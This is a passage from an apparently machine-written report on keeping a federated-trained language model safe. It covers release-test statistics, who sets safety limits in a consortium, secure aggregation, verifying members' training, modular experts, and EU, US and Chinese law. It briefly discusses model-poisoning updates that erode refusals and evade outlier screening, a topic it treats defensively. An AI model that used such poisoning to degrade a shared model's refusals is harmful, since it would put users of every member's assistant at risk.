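Another weakness of public prompts is that clients may train on them, deliberately or by accident. For this reason, the evaluation programme NIST started in July 2026 hides its test data from developers, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A consortium can do the same by asking an outside tester to write the release prompts and keep them from both the clients and the server.

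### A release rule

The release rule proposed here applies an outcome constraint to the worst client and the worst category. It has four conditions:

1. For every client's final version and every category of harm, the 95 percent upper limit on the harmful-answer rate is no higher than the agreed maximum.
2. No client's version refuses more than an agreed share of that client's harmless questions.
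3. People have checked a sample of the judge's verdicts in each category, as well as the answers on which judges disagree.
4. The release prompts are new, and the testers use them for one decision only.

With three clients and five categories, the first condition covers 15 groups. The confidence level needs no adjustment for this, because a model with one unsafe group has to pass in that group as well as all the others, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. The difficulty is that good models may fail. The table assumes a limit of 1 percent and a model whose true rate is 0.1 percent in every group:

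| Failures allowed per group | Prompts per group | Chance that one group passes | Chance that all 15 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 1% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 28% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 67% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 89% |

This model would fail the smallest test almost every time, even though its failure rate is a tenth of the limit. It would usually pass with 773 prompts per group, but that requires 11,595 prompts across the 15 groups. If all the clients use the shared model unchanged, with the same instructions and filters, they can share one set of prompts per category, which cuts the total to 3,865. They could also accept a looser limit for less serious harms. For a limit of 3 percent, 99 prompts are enough if none produces a failure.

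If the model fails, the server can repair it and try again, but each further attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. A version with a true failure rate of 2 percent has a 0.2 percent chance of passing all 299 prompts. If the server tested 100 such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 21 percent. The consortium should therefore use a separate set of prompts to monitor training, choose one version, and only then run the release test.

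## Deciding who sets the safety minimum and who answers for it

Somebody has to choose the numbers in a release rule, such as the maximum rate of harmful answers. Consortium members will often disagree about them, and numbers that suited the founders may not suit members who join later.

### Five members and five limits

Suppose a bank and a charity that runs a crisis helpline join the three organisations. All five agree to test the model on the same list of harmful requests, but they want different limits on the share it may answer: 0.5 percent for the tutoring company, 1 percent for the helpline, 2 percent for the telephone company, 3 percent for the bank and 5 percent for the pharmacists' supplier, which expects to lose useful answers under a stricter limit. The telephone company runs the server, and an outside standard would set the limit at 1 percent. These figures are invented.

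| Who decides | Five members | Tutoring company leaves the five | Two firms that want 5% join the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server operator | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Majority vote (a tie goes to the stricter limit) | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Any member can block a release | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Every member must consent to a limit | up to 5% | up to 5% | up to 5% |
| Outside standard | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An operator can decide quickly, and its limit doesn't move when members come and go. But the other members have no protection if it changes its mind, and it may already control the client shares and the repair data. If the telephone company left, the consortium would lose both its server and its decision-maker.

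A majority vote settles on the middle preference as long as each member likes a limit less the further it is from the one it prefers. The weakness of this rule is that new members can shift the middle. Two permissive newcomers raise the limit from 2 to 3 percent, and an existing member could get the same effect by enrolling its subsidiaries. The founders can make loosening harder than tightening, for example by requiring four fifths of the votes to loosen the limit. With seven members that means six votes, and only four want to loosen it. The drawback is that any two of the original five can keep a strict limit in place after the reason for it has gone.

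If each member can block the release of a model it considers unsafe, the strictest member sets the limit. If each member can instead block the adoption of a limit, the effect is nearly the opposite, and the pharmacists' supplier can hold out for 5 percent. An agreement that grants "a veto on safety matters" without specifying which kind would leave the most important question open. A veto over releases also lets its holder bargain for other things, such as a larger share in the average.

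The outside standard sets the same minimum whoever belongs to the consortium. It can also take account of people who might be poisoned or defrauded with the assistant's help and who have no vote under the other rules. But a member who can't accept the standard has to leave, and the approach works only if a suitable standard exists.

A mixture of methods is probably the most workable. The five members could apply the limit only to requests that all of them want refused, have an independent evaluator set its value, and allow votes only to tighten it. These limits are outcome constraints. The members could choose a weight floor in the same ways, but they would first have to fix the scales of their rewards.

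Changes in membership affect the model as well as the votes. With FedAvg, nobody can cleanly remove a departing member's contribution, because later rounds have built on it, but its influence fades as the others continue training. If the tutoring company leaves, the consortium loses its strictest voter and the updates that most strongly train the model to refuse. The consortium should retest the model after every departure, and test a newcomer's first updates before including them.

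### What secure aggregation hides

Enforcing the limit is harder under secure aggregation, which hides what each member sends. Each pair of members agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total.

Suppose the tutoring company, the pharmacists' supplier and the telephone company want to send 2, 5 and 3 for one parameter. The tutoring company shares the number 40 with the supplier and 8 with the telephone company, and the other two share 17. They send:

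- tutoring company: 2 + 40 + 8 = 50
- pharmacists' supplier: 5 − 40 + 17 = −18
- telephone company: 3 − 8 − 17 = −22

The three messages add up to 10, the correct total, but the server can't work out the individual updates from them. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and extra steps to handle members that drop out midway.

Secure aggregation therefore rules out screening individual updates and testing members' copies, though the server can still test and repair the combined model. It also protects privacy less well in a small group, because if four of the five members pool their updates, they can subtract them from the total and recover the fifth. The server could split the members into a pair and a group of three and test each group's average, which would narrow down the source of a problem. But every regrouping reveals more about individual members, particularly if their updates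 change little between rounds.

Members can instead prove cryptographically that their hidden updates do not exceed an agreed length. That would stop a client from multiplying its gradients to gain influence, but not the attack in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, where the malicious updates were closer to the shared model than the honest ones.

The privacy members would give up by showing their updates depends on how much the parameters reveal. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tried to recover training documents from a model trained on mathematical texts. They gave it the first 32 tokens (short pieces of text) of 10,000 documents and sampled ten continuations of each. At least one continuation closely matched the original for 1.6 percent of documents, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that had never seen the texts. That recovery rate may be acceptable for textbooks but not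 for helpline conversations. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommended differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the parameters can reveal about any one example.

Five companies under contract could let an independent screener see their individual updates and forbid it from sharing them. Secure aggregation makes more sense for phones, whose owners can't negotiate such terms.

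### Checking how members trained

Hardware attestation can reduce how much members must trust the screener. A processor runs a program in a protected area and signs a record identifying that program, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The server could run its screening code this way and release only the average and any warnings. Members could verify the signature and know that nobody had read their updates, which would remove most of the conflict between screening and privacy.

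Members could also run their training code in a protected area. The signature would then show which code ran, but a member could still feed harmful examples to approved software. This attestation also requires suitable processors and trust in their manufacturer, and a member that owns the machine has more opportunity to tamper with it than an outsider.

A cryptographic proof of training removes the need to trust the hardware. The member commits to a dataset and proves that its update results from training on it, without revealing the data. However, generating the proof is slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving ten steps in each of 100 rounds would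 take each member more than ten days, and a 6.7-billion-parameter language model is 670 times as large as that network.

Checking takes much less computation when the verifier knows the inputs. The company Prime Intellect relied on this when it trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on volunteers' computers, as *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes. The volunteers' machines generated answers and used a method called TOPLOC to record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A trusted machine then recomputed those states and compared them with the fingerprints. Producing the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1 percent, and checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. TOPLOC can detect a volunteer who secretly uses a different or compressed model.

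TOPLOC works because the verifier has the model and the prompt. In federated alignment, the server can't repeat the members' training because it lacks their data. An auditor on a member's premises could, if the member stored its data and random seeds for every round. If a member cheated in 30 of 100 rounds and the auditor repeated ten rounds at random, the auditor would have a 98 percent chance of catching it. If the member cheated in only ten rounds, the chance would drop to 67 percent. The auditor must also allow for small differences between graphics processors and read the data, since harmful examples can produce a reproducible update.

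Canary prompts are the check that takes the least effort. The server gives each member a few nonsense questions with fixed answers, different for every member, to mix into its training data. If the combined model learns four members' answers but not the fifth's, the fifth may have skipped the agreed training. The check works under secure aggregation, but averaging weakens each canary, and a member that did the training might still fail. Passing is also weak evidence, because a member can train on its canaries and on harmful answers at the same time.

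### Who controls the objective in real projects

In the best-known multi-party projects, the parties have much less say over the objective than members of the consortium would.

| Project | What outsiders contribute | Who sets the training objective | What the published work measures or protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's phone keyboard | Typing data, used on the phone | Google | Prediction accuracy and privacy |
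| INTELLECT-2 | Computing power | Prime Intellect | Correct answers and honest computation |
| FlexOlmo | Modules trained on private data (simulated) | Ai2 for the shared model, data owners for their modules | Knowledge, reasoning, writing and data leakage |

Google uses federated training to teach its keyboard to predict the next word. Google chooses the model and the training task, and phone owners have no say in either. The keyboard can suggest an offensive word, but it doesn't answer requests, so its success is little evidence that a model will keep refusing harmful requests after federated training.

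Prime Intellect let anyone with suitable hardware join, but its own trusted machines computed every update. Jaghouar and colleagues report that rewards came from automatic checks of mathematics and code. The software assigned problems using a reproducible random seed so that volunteers couldn't choose easy ones. These safeguards protect the objective from volunteers but don't test whether it is safe.

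FlexOlmo, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, comes closest to shared control. Ai2 first trains a public model, and each data owner then trains an additional module, called an expert, while the public model stays fixed. A router selects which experts process each token. Because the experts stay separate instead of being averaged, an owner can withdraw its expert later. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. In Ai2's newsletter (2025), its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, presented this option to withdraw as a main attraction of the design.

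For safety, the right to withdraw can be a problem. Shi and colleagues' main benchmarks didn't include refusals, but Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, applied a similar design to later training stages and included an expert for safety. They added the experts one at a time and averaged the results of five safety benchmarks:

| Model | Safety score | Overall score |
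|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| With mathematics expert | 69.5 | 38.9 |
| With code expert added | 72.4 | 42.3 |
| With tool-use expert added | 74.9 | 46.5 |
| With safety expert added | 94.0 | 49.1 |

If one member had trained the safety expert and then left with it, the score might fall back to about 75. Morrison and colleagues didn't test a withdrawal, because they added experts and retrained the router each time, and a single team trained all the experts. Still, a consortium that uses this design should own the safety expert jointly and not let any member withdraw it.

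The other experts' training data also affected safety. The mathematics expert scored 43.2 for safety when trained on mathematics data alone, which was below the starting model, and 72.7 when general instruction data was mixed in. Requiring every member to include a common dataset in its training could therefore protect safety without giving anyone access to private data.

Danish Foundation Models, a project for Danish-language AI, is building on FlexOlmo so that hospitals, universities and public bodies can contribute without pooling their data. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the project wants users to be able to download only the experts they need and run them on their own hardware. If safety were a separate expert, a user who wanted only the Danish and law experts could leave it out. A consortium that lets users assemble their own model would need to build refusals into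 the part that everyone receives.

### Who counts as the provider in the EU

The EU AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address consortia that have different organisations develop a model for them. The provider is then usually the coordinator, but might be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

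For the five members, the answer depends first on who built the original model. If the telephone company built it and the others train it on the company's behalf, the federated rounds are part of the same model's development, and the company remains the provider. If the five began with another company's open model, they are "downstream modifiers", who become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

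A federated project will rarely come near that threshold. Suppose the starting model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and each of five members trains it for ten steps in each of 100 rounds, with 16 examples of 500 tokens per step. Together they process 40 million tokens. Since training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, they use about 1/125,000 of the threshold amount.

The computing test is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model has become less safe. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, 100 harmless examples were enough to undo most of a model's refusals. The Commission could still decide that such a change had significantly altered the model's systemic risk, but the test would not detect it.

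It is also unclear how to count several modifiers, because the test refers to a single one. In FlexOlmo, the public model was trained on 1 trillion tokens and each of seven experts on another 50 billion. If every token took the same computing power, each owner would have used 5 percent of the original amount, well below the one-third threshold, but together they would have used 35 percent. The Commission's approach to consortia suggests that a coordinator should add up the contributions, and a cautious coordinator would.

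### What the provider has to do

A provider has to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If it became a provider by modifying an existing model, these duties cover only the modification. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation but still need the copyright policy and the summary. A federated coordinator would have to summarise data it has never seen, so the members' agreement should require each member to describe its data.

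The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The models in the federated experiments are far too small to reach the threshold for this presumption. Documentation for smaller general-purpose models must include test results, but the Act sets no minimum score.

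The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice doesn't set a safety minimum. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe the code as a voluntary tool that explains how to comply. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Each provider defines the acceptable level of risk in its own framework. A consortium can borrow this structure but still has to set its own minimum.

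These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

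Members can also complain about their own coordinator. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model and believe its provider has broken the rules, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. A bank that received no usable documentation from the server operator could use the first channel.

Each member may separately be the provider of the assistant it sells. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027. The filters and instructions a member adds are part of its own product, so the consortium should record which version of the shared model each member received and what the member changed.

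### Data protection and liability

Keeping data in place doesn't exempt a project from data-protection law. In the guidance *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), data-protection authorities warn against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous. Each member needs a legal basis for training on personal data and has to keep that data secure. Before training starts, someone also has to assess whether outsiders could extract personal data from what the members exchange.

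The guidance is less reliable on safety. It suggests that poisoning can usually be mitigated by looking for outlying updates, but the median and Krum gave almost no protection in the language-model experiments of Ye and colleagues. It also describes giving more weight to clients whose data are statistically similar to the others', treating similarity as a sign of quality. In the consortium, that could reduce the influence of the tutoring company or the helpline simply because their users ask different questions. The guidance also suggests adding one client's update to the shared model and measuring whether the model improves. This is safer for those two clients, and if the measurement includes refusals, a cautious client gets credit for them.

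The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers liability for damage, which the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat one member's adapter update as a component after the server has averaged it with four others.

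The five can agree among themselves how to share such costs. A sensible contract would make each member pay for damage caused by its own changes and split the cost of faults in the shared model. To apply it, they would need signed records of every update, the client shares used in every round and the test results for every release. If secure aggregation hides the updates, the members can keep their own copies and give the server only a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which would later show whether anyone had altered the copies.

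### Rules outside the EU

California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, so it would not cover a consortium that tunes a small model. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but largely lets them decide the content. Britain's government chose in its 2023 white paper on AI to rely on existing regulators.

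None of these laws and policies sets a minimum objective weight for safety, and neither does the EU's AI Act or its code. China's rules come closer, with numerical limits on a model's behaviour rather than on weights. The country's 2023 measures on generative AI make the company that offers a service responsible for its content. Under a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003 (2024), that company should test the model on at least 300 questions it should refuse, covering political content as well as violence and discrimination. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them, and no more than 5 percent of a second set that it should answer. This is an outcome constraint with a matching limit on needless refusals, but it allows as many failures as the most permissive of the five members would accept.
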